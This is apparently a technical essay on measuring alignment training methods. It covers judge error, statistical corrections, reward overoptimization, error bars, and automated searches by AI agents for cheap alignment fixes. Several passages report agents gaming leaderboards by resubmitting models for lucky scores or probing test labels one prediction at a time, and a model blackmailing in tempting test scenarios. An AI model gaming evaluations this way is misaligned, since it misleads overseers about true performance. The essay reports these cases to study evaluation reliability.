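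Trying a test on models known to differ is one way to check its sensitivity. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned two small models on medical advice and varied the share of subtly harmful advice from none to all. Kaplan also compared two sets of answers from the same model, which should show no difference, to measure how much of an apparent change could be noise.

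In a preliminary test of seven traits, the overall score stayed the same, even though the models had changed in how much they sought resources for themselves and how readily they accepted human oversight. Kaplan then wrote new questions about these two traits, so the change wasn't measured with the same data used to choose them.

The results also depended on whether the model reasoned before answering. With reasoning on, Qwen3.5-9B gave much the same answers after training on 75% harmful advice as after training only on correct advice. With reasoning off, the same trained models gave steadily worse answers as the harmful share of their training data increased. A developer who tested only with reasoning on could have judged two quite different training sets equally safe. Kaplan deliberately made these two small models worse, so it is uncertain how often ordinary training methods differ in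 ways that an evaluation misses.

### How judge error shrinks and creates gaps

Suppose people would prefer method A's response to method B's on a share w of prompts. A judge agrees with them with probability a, whichever response is better. It chooses A's response when it correctly recognizes a better one or mistakes a worse one for better, so the observed win rate p is

$$p = aw + (1-a)(1-w), \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad p - \tfrac12 = (2a-1)\big(w-\tfrac12\big)$$

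Random errors by a judge with accuracy a multiply a model's lead over 50% by 2a − 1. At 70% accuracy, the multiplier is 0.4, so a true win rate of 60% appears as 54%. With 200 prompts, the standard error is about 3.5 points, which makes 54% hard to tell from a tie. Matching the precision of a perfect judge would take about six times as many prompts.

Spangher and colleagues used 200 prompts and a judge they estimated to be 70% accurate. If the judge were right 70% of the time on every kind of pair, a model that was better on every prompt would have an expected win rate of only 70%, yet GRPO reached 75% on summaries. Chance could account for some of the excess. The judge may also have been more accurate on these pairs than on those used to estimate its accuracy, or its mistakes may have favoured the trained models. Correcting the published win rates with the 70% figure would therefore be unreliable.

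When a judge marks single responses as correct or incorrect, its two kinds of mistakes often have different rates. Sensitivity, q₁, is the probability that it accepts a correct response, and specificity, q₀, is the probability that it rejects an incorrect one. If a model's true accuracy is θ, the judge accepts a share

$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

Suppose a judge accepts a fraction q₁ of correct answers and rejects a fraction q₀ of wrong ones. If these rates are the same for both models, the measured gap between the models is the true gap multiplied by q₁ + q₀ − 1, known as Youden's J. If the rates differ, the judge can create a gap where none exists. For example, suppose two models are each right 70% of the time, and the judge accepts 90% of correct answers from both. If it rejects 70% of one model's wrong answers and 90% of the other's, it will score them at 72% and 66%.

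*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models used as judges overestimate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same family. A judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is grading will mark the wrong answer correct.

Comparing training methods on one starting model avoids some of this problem, because both models come from the same family. Kaplan argues that a judge's biases cancel when it rates a model before and after a change, as long as the biases stay the same and the judge doesn't overlook the change entirely. But training can alter the length and style of the answers, and the biases may change as a result.

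### Correcting for known error

If the judge's error rates are known, one can solve the last equation for the true accuracy. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction, which comes from medical testing:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p - (1-\hat q_0)}{\hat J}$$

The hats mark estimates. For a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, J is 0.6, and an observed score of 72% becomes (0.72 − 0.3)/0.6, or 70%.

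Estimating the judge's error rates requires human labels for some of the answers it has marked. In one example from Lee and colleagues, a confidence interval less than 10 points wide required about 200 labels, even with unlimited judged answers. Measuring a model's score to within one point either way would take about 5,000, because the interval's width shrinks with the square root of the number of labels. Reference labels in *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) cost about 16 times as much as judge scores, so 200 labels would cost about as much as 3,200 judge scores.

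If the error rates are estimated once and used for both methods, the corrected gap is the observed gap divided by J. With a useful judge, J lies between 0 and 1, so this correction makes the gap larger but can never change which method is ahead. If the judge treats the two models differently, the correction also magnifies the error this causes in the observed gap.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, showed this on multiple-choice questions with known answers. On biology, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge, Mistral Large, scored it 12.7 points lower. The shared correction increased that false deficit to 33 points (95% interval 19 to 49). The judge was hardly better than guessing on Gemma's answers (J = 0.09, compared with 0.38 on Qwen's).

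Checking that J is similar for both models helps, but it isn't enough when the models are nearly tied. On mathematics, Gemma's true lead was 0.3 points, and the difference in J could have been due to chance. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

It is safer to label some answers from each model. Prediction-powered inference starts from the human-labelled accuracy on those answers, Ȳ, and adjusts it using the judge's scores on the full test and on the labelled answers:

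$$\hat\theta = \bar Y + \lambda\,(\hat p_{\text{test}} - \hat p_{\text{labelled}})$$

When the judge is poor, the weight λ is small and the estimate depends mostly on the human labels. For mathematics, Fiedler's estimates with this method were within about one point of the true gap. For biology, the method correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at about 14 points when the true lead was 4.8.

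Lee and colleagues show that, unlike the older formula, this method can be biased when the labelled answers contain a different share of correct ones from the test. Their correction still works in this case if the judge's error rates stay the same. A developer comparing two training methods can avoid much of this problem by labelling a random sample of each model's test responses. Both approaches also treat human labels as the truth, even though people make mistakes and disagree.

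### Safety judges and safety benchmarks

Judging safety can be harder than judging general quality. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) found that language-model judges agreed with human raters on 62–71% of safety judgements, and on fewer than 60% of those about self-harm. If we treat the overall agreement rates as accuracy, and assume judges are equally likely to err whichever response is safer, a true win rate of 60% would be measured as 52–54%. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges were worse at spotting unsafe financial advice than explicit violence. Scores may therefore understate the benefit of a method that improves safety mainly in subtle cases.

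Other studies report much higher agreement. In *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025), pairs of judges from a panel of five agreed on an average of 89.1% of verdicts. In *Style Over Substance* (2026), all eight judges agreed on 55.5% of replies, which is consistent with a similar rate of agreement between pairs. If each of eight judges independently matched the correct verdict 93% of the time, any two would agree on about 87% of replies, but all eight would agree on only about 56%. Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, because judges can share the same mistakes.

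*Style Over Substance* also tested whether judges changed their verdicts when the wording around a reply changed but its content didn't. One judge reversed 19.9% of its verdicts, compared with 0.4–3.5% for other judges. Telling that judge to ignore tone and disclaimers and grade only harmful content that a user could act on reduced its rate to 1.7%. Improving a judge's instructions costs far less than collecting the thousands of human labels needed for a statistical correction, so it is worth trying first.

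Training methods can teach different styles of refusal, and the wording of a refusal can affect its safety score. *SARSteer* (2025), a study of audio-language models, compared a judge's verdicts with human labels on 500 responses. The judge labeled 43 safe responses as unsafe and only three unsafe responses as safe. In all 43 cases, the model refused and then added harmless material, such as an explanation of the danger or a legitimate alternative. Such a judge could rate a method that teaches helpful refusals as less safe than one that teaches bare refusals.

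*SARSteer* treats its measured safety improvement as, if anything, an underestimate, because the judge exaggerates risk. That would follow if the judge exaggerated risk equally often on both models' safe responses. If the safety training changed how often refusals came with explanations, the measured improvement could be too high or too low.

A judge that agrees closely with people on one model's responses may not do so on another's. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) studied tests that use adversarial prompts to draw out harmful responses, and found that judges validated on one model's responses did worse on other models' responses, at times close to chance. A judge checked only on the starting model therefore needs to be checked again on responses from each trained model.

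Even when scored accurately, a safety benchmark may mostly measure general capability. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues combined ordinary benchmarks into a general capability score for many models. They found that many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with this score, so a more capable model would often seem safer without any specific improvement in safety. Two alignment methods applied to the same pretrained model will usually produce similarly capable models, so a benchmark that mostly tracks capability may give them about the same score even when one is easier to misuse. Developers can reduce this risk by testing models directly on harmful requests and on harmless requests that a model might wrongly refuse.

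### Training against an imperfect reward

An evaluation score is less trustworthy when training has optimized the same measure. PPO and GRPO make responses with high rewards more likely, including responses that the reward model overrates. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its labels. As they optimized a language model against a smaller reward model, its score from that reward model kept rising, while its score from the large one rose at first and then fell.

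When they generated many responses and kept the one with the highest reward, the gain on the large model's score followed approximately

$$R(d) = d\,(c_1 - c_2 d)$$

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and c₁ and c₂ are positive constants for a given reward model. The gain is greatest at d = c₁/(2c₂) and disappears at twice that distance. Stopping training when the reward is highest may therefore mean stopping too late.

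Developers should compare methods on a measure that none of them used in training. Scoring PPO and DPO with PPO's reward model would favour PPO, because PPO was trained to raise that score directly. Spangher and colleagues compared rewards with win rates from another judge and found that some algorithms earned high rewards while repeating identical outputs. Choosing settings or checkpoints by their benchmark scores creates a milder form of the same problem.

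A separate measure can still miss damage if it reports only an average. Yue and Vance used GRPO to train Llama 3.1 8B to answer factual questions or say "I don't know" when it was unsure. The reward came from a strict judge that accepted only the 35% of the untrained model's answers that the judge was most confident in. Among the 750 training questions, the model correctly answered 12 about capitals of former states, and the judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, the model refused to answer 98% of the new questions about such capitals that it had answered correctly before training.

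When Yue and Vance prevented the model from writing "I don't know", it gave the right capital for 94% of the questions it had refused, so it hadn't forgotten the answers. They confirmed the cause with a reward they could set by hand. Changing only the rewards for those 12 training answers raised refusals on the new questions from 5% to 90%.

The usual summary figures didn't show which questions the models refused. Yue and Vance compared models trained with strict judges to models whose reward rejected answers at random, matched so that both groups abstained equally often. The two groups withheld about the same number of known answers, 25.5 and 26.6 per 100 new questions, but they refused different questions. A majority vote of five judges didn't help, because the judges were unsure about the same answers. The two models trained with that vote refused 85% and 95% of the questions about former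 capitals whose answers they had known.

A cheaper reward, which needed no judge or labels, did better. Yue and Vance rewarded the model for giving the most common answer among samples drawn from it before training, and for abstaining when those samples disagreed. On new questions, models trained this way scored on average within 0.2 points, on a 100-point scale, of models trained with the answer key. They refused only about one in ten questions about former capitals they had known.

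## Laboratory trials of cheap alignment methods against production training

A developer's production training is the full sequence of training it gives a model before release. It usually combines several methods with large amounts of data, so a cheap method that matched it could save far more than choosing between DPO and PPO. In August 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that a set of just over 2,000 examples had brought an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8 close to the released model's alignment score. Anthropic called this roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. An AI model had found the examples by trying over 50 solutions and keeping the best, which makes the score harder to interpret than one from a method chosen in advance.

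### Ten searches on small models

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, describes separate searches for ways to reduce ten alignment failures. Most of the study used open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. In each search, five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours. An agent read a survey of published work, proposed a training method and described it in writing before seeing any results. A monitoring model then checked the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or text written by the agent or a larger model. Each approved method had about 30 minutes of training time on one GPU. A separate program scored the trained model and posted the score on a leaderboard that all five agents could read.

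Each failure had three to five benchmarks. If a model scored s₀ on a benchmark before training and s afterwards, with 1 as a perfect score, the share of the safety gap it closed is

$$c = \frac{s - s_0}{1 - s_0}$$

The search score is the geometric mean of the shares of the gap that a method closes on each benchmark. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks scores 40%, although the ordinary average is 57%. A method scores zero if it leaves even one benchmark unimproved, so an agent can't succeed by training for a single test.

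The table shows the best search score for each failure and the larger model on which Chen and colleagues later tried a leading method.

| Failure | Model used in the search | Gap closed (%) | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Qwen3.5 2B | 96 | Qwen3.5 4B |
| Deception | Gemma 2 2B | 82 | Gemma 2 9B |
| Prompt injection | Qwen3.5 2B | 79 | Qwen3.5 4B |
| Jailbreaks | Phi-4-mini 3.8B | 67 | Olmo 3 7B |
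| Social bias | Olmo 3 7B | 60 | Phi-4 14B |
| Privacy violation | Phi-4-mini 3.8B | 57 | Phi-4 14B |
| Power seeking | Llama 3.2 3B | 41 | Phi-4 14B |
| Hallucination | Llama 3.2 3B | 40 | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Concealing uncertainty | Olmo 3 7B | 39 | Phi-4 14B |
| Sycophancy | Qwen3.5 2B | 26 | Qwen3.5 4B |

For each failure, Chen and colleagues chose the small model with the most room to improve. A model with fewer faults might gain less from the same training.

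These scores are also noisier than ordinary percentages. The benchmarks average about 200 questions. On one hallucination benchmark, the untrained model scored 57.7%, leaving a gap of 42.3 points to a perfect score. If training raised the score to 80%, the standard error would be 2.8 points on the benchmark but 6.7 points as a percentage of that gap. With three such benchmarks, the search score would have a standard error of about four points, not counting training variance.

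### Keeping the best of many scores

The agents tried between 44 and 221 methods for each failure, so the best score is partly luck. If all the methods were equally good and each were scored once, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ, the best of 10 scores would on average exceed the methods' true quality by 1.5σ, the best of 50 by 2.2σ and the best of 150 by 2.6σ. With a σ of four points, the best of 150 methods would look about 11 points better than it is.

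The error is smaller when the methods really differ, because the winner then owes more of its lead to quality. If their true quality also follows a normal distribution, with standard deviation τ, the winner's score overstates its quality by an average of

$$m_n\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\tau^2}}$$

where m_n is the multiplier for n methods, such as 2.2 for 50. With σ at four points and τ at 15, the best of 150 would be overrated by less than three points. The agents' methods varied a lot in quality, so this is probably closer to the truth than 11 points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their reported scores are biased upwards for this reason.

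Selection also affects the comparison with human researchers. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the deception gap on average and the researchers 20%. But the 85% is still biased upward because it averages the winners of several searches, while the 20% averages all six human ideas. The best human idea that passed the capability checks closed 51%, and another closed 68% but failed them. Comparing the best results, 82% for the agents and 51% for the researchers, reduces the difference from 65 points to 31. The agents could also learn from about 160 results, whereas the researchers had up to eight hours to write a proposal and couldn't revise it. Anthropic says this isn't a direct comparison.

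Some agents deliberately exploited the noise. A monitor flagged cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted the same model hoping for a luckier score. One agent called this "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". One resubmission reached the top three of its leaderboard, but none of the methods Chen and colleagues reported came from a flagged attempt.

Results also varied between searches. Chen and colleagues repeated the sycophancy search without some of the agents' tools, and the results ranged from 17% to 29%. They ran each version once and found that repeating the same version could change the result by more than removing a tool did. They trained each human idea three times with different seeds, but the leaderboard scores generally come from one run per method.

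### Fresh tests and larger models

Chen and colleagues hid one benchmark per failure from the agents to test the winning methods on fresh questions. The top-ranked method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. If training had made no difference, this would happen by chance about one time in 1,024, so the searches found real improvements. This result doesn't confirm the sizes of the improvements in the table, which come from the benchmarks used in the search.

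Testing on a single hidden benchmark can also fail to reveal overfitting. In another experiment, the agents searched for a defence against prompt injection using only one benchmark. The winning defence closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but only 2.0% on a second and −11.9% on a third, where training had made the model worse. It also closed 69.4% of the gap on InjecAgent, the hidden benchmark in the main prompt-injection search, so a developer who checked only InjecAgent would have concluded that the defence worked generally.

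Chen and colleagues also used Petri, an open-source tool in which one language model invents a scenario and talks to the model being tested. A judge rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. The chosen methods did better than the untrained models on almost every failure, in conversations of one, three and five turns. For two failures, the team also audited methods lower on the leaderboard, using 100 conversations for each failure.

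| Method audited | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| 1st percentile of the leaderboard | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Chosen for the main results | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Methods near the middle of the leaderboard did about as well in these audits as the chosen ones. For deception, the mid-ranked method did slightly better, but each score is uncertain by about 0.6, so the difference means little. The later part of the search may have improved benchmark scores without making the models much safer in conversation, though four methods per failure are too few to be sure.

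The deception audit also shows a much smaller improvement than the benchmarks. The search closed about four-fifths of the benchmark gap, but the audit score fell by only 1.8 of the 6.5 points that separated the untrained model from a perfect rating, or 28%. For prompt injection, the audit score fell by 6.6 of 7.7 points, or 86%, which is close to the benchmark result. Petri rates only the worst moment of a conversation, so a model can improve in most of its replies and still get a poor rating.

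Ruling out a lucky training run requires repeating the training, because retesting the same model only corrects for lucky scoring. Applying the methods to the larger models did this, and the gains on the hidden benchmarks persisted for all ten failures. In four cases the larger model also came from a different family, which makes it less likely that the methods exploited a quirk of one model. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, so this is good evidence of transfer between small models but little evidence about much larger ones.

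Anthropic says the fixes didn't degrade the models' capabilities, but the check was too small to establish this. It used 200 to 300 questions per test and would usually pass a method unless a score fell by more than 11 to 13 points. Scores on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, fell for all ten reported methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Noise could explain any one of these drops, but it doesn't easily explain all ten. The fix for reward hacking also lowered the score on grade-school mathematics by 10 points.

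### The trial on Claude Opus 4.8

For the production trial, Chen and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5 as the researcher and an early checkpoint of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8 as the model to improve. The checkpoint had already had some supervised training with alignment-relevant data, but not most of Anthropic's production alignment training. Sonnet 5 could create training data but couldn't change the training method. It worked on all ten failures together, using Petri scores instead of benchmarks. Chen and colleagues rejected any solution that made one failure significantly worse, increased refusals of harmless requests, or made the model more aware of being tested.

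Sonnet 5 tried over 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one that passed these checks used the small dataset and closed 65% of the gap, while production training closed 72% for the released Opus 4.8. "Nearly matching" is a fair description if a loss of seven percentage points is acceptable.

The 65% has less support than the results on small models. The search optimized for Petri scores, and Petri was also the final test. Chen and colleagues did not confirm the winner's score with a hidden benchmark, a second training run or a larger model, and they give no error bars for either figure. If the noise in the scores had a standard deviation of three points and the 50 solutions were equally good, the winner's expected score on a fresh audit would be about 58%. If the solutions' true quality had a standard deviation of 10 points, it would be about 63%. The winner's score was the best of 50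 and the released model's was not, so the true shortfall is probably more than seven points.

The checks for side effects are open to the same bias. Chen and colleagues ran similar week-long searches on open models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. In the 32B search, the best accepted solution scored 21.6% and the best rejected one 48.0%, and every solution between them failed the check on refusing harmless requests. The accepted solution passed that check right at the limit, and the 72B winner was almost as close. When refusing more raises the safety score, picking the highest scorer that passes will favour models whose refusal rates happened to be underestimated. A fresh audit should therefore remeasure both refusals and safety.

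### What the 15,000-fold ratio counts

The 15,000 figure appears in Anthropic's announcement but not in the technical report. Anthropic gives it in the same sentence as the number of training examples and provides no compute or cost figures, so it is most naturally read as a ratio of examples. The winning dataset had just over 2,000 examples according to the announcement and about 2,400 according to the technical report. On that reading, production alignment would have used about 30 to 36 million examples, but Anthropic gives no total to check this against.

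Chen and colleagues compare a set of 2,400 examples with the data used in published training pipelines. Tülu 3 used roughly 300,000 preference pairs, or 125 times as many examples, and Meta's Llama 2-Chat used over 1.4 million human comparisons, or about 580 times as many. Those pipelines trained different models for broader purposes, so the comparison shows only that 2,400 is a small number.

A ratio of examples can be far from a ratio of costs, because examples differ in length and a rollout costs more to produce than a template. The ratio of 15,000 also leaves out the search that found the winning solution. If all 50 solutions used about as much data as the winner, Sonnet 5's search trained on 120,000 examples, and the ratio falls to 300. Each solution also needed an audit. In the searches on the 32B and 72B models, an audit took 548 conversations, so 50 audits of that size would take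 27,400, over ten times the number of examples in the winning dataset. Each of those two searches had 96 H100 GPUs for a week, or about 16,000 GPU-hours.

Anthropic could spread the cost of its search over several models if the same 2,400 examples worked on each, but nobody has tested that. The examples also depend on the checkpoint's earlier supervised training, so they can't replace all of production alignment. The ratio counts every example used in production training, although the score covers only ten failures and many of those examples may have served other purposes.

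Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports a smaller ratio, a 28-fold gain in efficiency, which seems to be measured in tokens. A dataset of 3 million tokens improved results on an evaluation as much as an earlier dataset had, which implies that the earlier one contained about 84 million tokens. Token counts are a better guide to training cost than example counts.

### The weak-to-strong trial

An earlier Anthropic project took a method found on small models and tried it on a production model. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, studied how to train a strong model when the only labels come from a weaker one. This resembles the problem people would face in supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The strong model had 4 billion parameters and the weak one 0.5 billion, and the task was to predict which of two chat responses people would prefer. The measure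 was the performance gap recovered:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{S - S_{\text{weak}}}{S_{\text{ceiling}} - S_{\text{weak}}}$$

S is the strong model's score after training on the weak model's labels, S_weak is the weak model's score, and S_ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct labels.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days. Their 800 hours of work cost about $18,000, including model training. The researchers' labour would have cost a similar amount, $16,800, if both worked eight hours a day at the $150 an hour that Anthropic paid people in the later study. The $18,000 was the cost of discovering a method and doesn't measure the cost of training with it.

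The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they could use test scores to guide their search. Some agents trained with many seeds, kept the best model and used it to train the next. Others changed one prediction at a time and watched the score to work out the correct label. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) says the team detected and disqualified attempts to game the test, but even agents that didn't try to game it benefited from repeated scoring.

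Tests on new tasks better show how well the methods generalize. After some retuning, the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code. Another leading method recovered 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code. Wen and colleagues explain that this second method relied on the strong model's untrained predictions, which were much weaker for code.

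The production trial used Claude Sonnet 4 and a dataset of preferences about helpfulness. The best configuration improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's announcement says the trial used the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had recovered 0.78 of the gap, so nobody seems to have tried the 0.97 method on a production model. The tested method estimates which of the weak model's labels are wrong, partly from the strong model's own preference between the two responses. On the production data, those preferences were too weak to correct many labels, and Wen and colleagues suspect that a better way of eliciting them would have helped. Because the trial tested only one method and one way of eliciting preferences, its failure is weak evidence that other methods would fail too.

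The Opus 4.8 result doesn't contradict this failure, because Sonnet 5 searched for data on the production checkpoint itself, so nothing had to transfer from a smaller model. Neither study shows a method found on small models improving a production model. Developers who want to benefit from automated search may therefore have to run it on the model they plan to release, where each attempt costs more.

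### What production training must also achieve

Production training has to work in situations that the tests don't cover. *Teaching Claude why* describes how Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on invented scenarios that tempt an AI to misbehave. Its blackmail rate in such tests fell almost to zero, but in situations far from its training data it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or later models. These models differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data, but it shows that a model can score almost perfectly on one kind of test and still misbehave in other situations. Sonnet 5's search chose data by Petri scores alone, so it could have produced a similar result.

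An audit can miss rare failures. If a model behaves well in all 548 conversations of an audit, its true failure rate in similar conversations could still be as high as one in 180, with 95% confidence. That rate would be far too high for a serious failure in a widely used model. Two models could both pass such an audit even if one failed a hundred times as often as the other.

Anthropic lists failures that the study didn't measure, such as political bias, and notes that the accepted solutions may have harmed abilities outside the study's three capability tests. Wen and colleagues add that a production method must run efficiently on the available hardware and work with existing training software.

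The improvement also has to last through any later training. Anthropic did not test whether its gains persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, and later training might easily undo a change made with a few thousand examples. Production alignment might be more durable, but Anthropic did not test that either. Researchers could compare the two by giving the same later training to a model aligned with the 2,400 examples and one aligned by the production procedure, then auditing both again.

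## Statistics for deciding whether two methods differ

Anthropic gave no error bars for the 65% and 72% in its Opus 4.8 trial, so readers can't tell how much of the gap could be due to chance. An error bar estimates how far a result would move if someone repeated the measurement, and its width depends on what they change when they repeat it. Testing the same two models on new questions might move the difference between them by a point or two, while retraining the models might move it by five.

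### Error bars from the test questions

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a test's questions as a random sample from a much larger pool of similar ones. If sᵢ is the model's score on question i and s̄ is its average over n questions, the standard error of that average is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2}$$

For answers that are either right or wrong, the standard error is almost exactly √(s̄(1 − s̄)/n). If the two models from the first example, which scored 76% and 75%, had been tested on 1,000 questions, their standard errors would be 1.35 and 1.37 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, so the first model's runs from 73.4% to 78.6%.

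If the models had answered different questions, the standard error of the difference would be √(1.35² + 1.37²), or 1.92 points, and the interval for the one-point lead would run from −2.8 to 4.8. Normally both models answer the same questions, many of which are easy for both or hard for both. Taking the difference on each question, dᵢ = s_{A,i} − s_{B,i}, removes that shared difficulty:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_i (d_i-\bar d)^2}$$

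Suppose both models are right on 664 questions and wrong on 154, the expensive one alone is right on 96, and the cheap one alone is right on 86. The standard error of the difference falls to 1.35 points, and the interval narrows to −1.6 to 3.6. Pairing adds no compute, but it requires both models' results on each question. Wang compared a very large number of model pairs and found that, when each model answers each question once, the paired standard error is usually close to that of a single model's score, as it is here. When a paper publishes only totals, readers can use the single model's standard error as a rough substitute.

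Averaging several sampled answers to each question narrows the confidence interval further. HumanEval, a programming test, has only 164 problems. For two models that each solve about half of them, Wang estimates that a difference becomes significant at about 11 percentage points without pairing, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with pairing and averaging. Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature to narrow the interval. The model may then answer a question it used to get right 60% of the time either correctly every time or incorrectly every time, and averaging more answers can't reduce the resulting variation between questions.

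These formulas assume that the questions are independent. Reading tests often ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage may miss them all. Miller corrects for this by adding up the deviations within each group of related questions, or cluster c, before squaring them:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i\in c}(s_i-\bar s)\Big)^{2}}$$

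When a model tends to get the questions in a cluster right or wrong together, their deviations add up instead of cancelling, which increases the standard error. With 200 passages of five questions each and a correlation of 0.5 within passages, a standard error of 1.35 points becomes 2.34. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, correcting for clustering raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. A comparison of two models uses the differences dᵢ in place of the scores. The correction may then be smaller, because a passage's difficulty cancels out if it is the same for both models. Translations or paraphrases of one question also form a cluster, as do repeated answers to it.

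### What these intervals leave out

All of these intervals describe two trained models. They allow for a change of questions, but not for a change of training run.

Wang compares models that differ only in their training seed. If the seed made no real difference, about 5% of such pairs would differ significantly at the 5% level. More than 5% did on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, and fewer did on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most likely continuation of a passage. A significance test on Natural Questions can therefore detect a real difference between two models trained with the same method.

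Measuring training variance requires total scores from separate training runs, because question-level results from a single run aren't enough. For the noise from sampled answers, Wang recommends calculating the noise separately for each question and combining the results. In a small simulation, the variance of this estimate was about 500 times smaller than that of an estimate from the total scores of five repeated tests. This method works because sampling noise in one answer doesn't affect the next. It doesn't work for training variance because a training seed changes the weights behind every answer, so its effects on different questions are correlated.

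The choice of judge and the wording of the prompt also add uncertainty. In the April version of *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) estimated that the usual standard errors were 43% too small for safety classification and 57% too small for MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. Correcting them would make the confidence intervals 1.8 to 2.3 times as wide. Adding test items doesn't reduce this uncertainty, because each one goes through the same judge and prompt. In Messing's simulations with conversations from Chatbot Arena, nominal 95% intervals based on 2,000 comparisons contained the true value only 78% of the time.

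The 40–60% range isn't a correction factor for comparisons of training methods, because the MMLU figure includes variation among the models under test, which such comparisons try to measure. A judge that is equally harsh on both models also leaves the difference between their scores unchanged. The remaining error comes from any tendency of a judge or prompt to favour one model on particular questions. In the safety data, judges' disagreements about particular replies accounted for 44% of the variance and prompt wording for less than 5%. Messing calculated that using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% but require nine times as many judge calls.

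### Adding training variance

Let σ be a method's training standard deviation, and suppose the developer trains R models with each method. The average of R runs has a training variance of σ²/R. If the two methods have the same σ and their runs are independent, training contributes

$$\mathrm{Var}_{\text{training}}(\bar S_A-\bar S_B) = \frac{2\sigma^2}{R}$$

to the variance of the difference. If their spreads differ, σ_A² + σ_B² replaces 2σ².

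With a σ of 2 points and one run of each method, this variance is 8 and the standard deviation is 2.8 points. Even with unlimited test questions, two equally good methods would differ by up to ±5.5 points 95% of the time. The 1,000-question test above adds 1.35² to the variance, which widens the range to only ±6.1 points. The interval for the expensive model's one-point lead is therefore −5.1 to 7.1, and adding more questions could narrow it by at most about a tenth.

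More runs narrow it much faster. The table gives the 95% band from training variance alone.

| Runs of each method | σ known to be 2 points | σ estimated as 2 points from these runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±5.5 | – |
| 2 | ±3.9 | ±8.6 |
| 3 | ±3.2 | ±4.5 |
| 5 | ±2.5 | ±2.9 |
| 10 | ±1.8 | ±1.9 |

The intervals in the last column are wider because a few runs give a poor estimate of σ, and the t distribution accounts for this. A developer who already has a good estimate of σ from earlier work can use much narrower intervals with two or three runs, but hardly narrower ones with ten.

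### The number of runs needed

Kirouane and Petrocheilos give a formula for the number of runs needed to detect a difference Δ. With n runs per method, the difference between the averages has a standard deviation of σ√(2/n). A test at the 5% level reports a difference when the observed gap exceeds z₁ = 1.96 of these. If the true gap is Δ, the observed one falls above Δ − z₂σ√(2/n) with 90% probability when z₂ = 1.28. The test will therefore detect the gap at least 90% of the time if

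$$\Delta - z_2\,\sigma\sqrt{2/n} \;\ge\; z_1\,\sigma\sqrt{2/n}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad n \ge 2\left(\frac{(z_1+z_2)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

For the Greek models, whose scores had a standard deviation of 4.4 points across seeds, detecting a gap of 6.3 points takes

$$2\left(\frac{3.24\times4.4}{6.3}\right)^2 \approx 10.2$$

or 11 runs per method. A gap of 3.2 points takes about 40. Kirouane and Petrocheilos could afford neither. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of runs, so small differences between noisy methods soon become too expensive to detect. With a σ of 2 points, a one-point gap needs about 84 runs per method, but with a σ of 0.5 it needs only six.

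These numbers are only as reliable as the estimate of σ. The Greek study had three runs, so its 95% interval for σ is wide, from 2.3 to 27.7 points. At the lower end, three runs per method would be enough to detect the 6.3-point gap, while at the upper end more than 400 would be needed. The formula also treats σ as known, and estimating it from the same runs requires roughly one more run per method. Accepting an 80% chance of detecting the gap (80% power) would reduce the 11 runs to eight.

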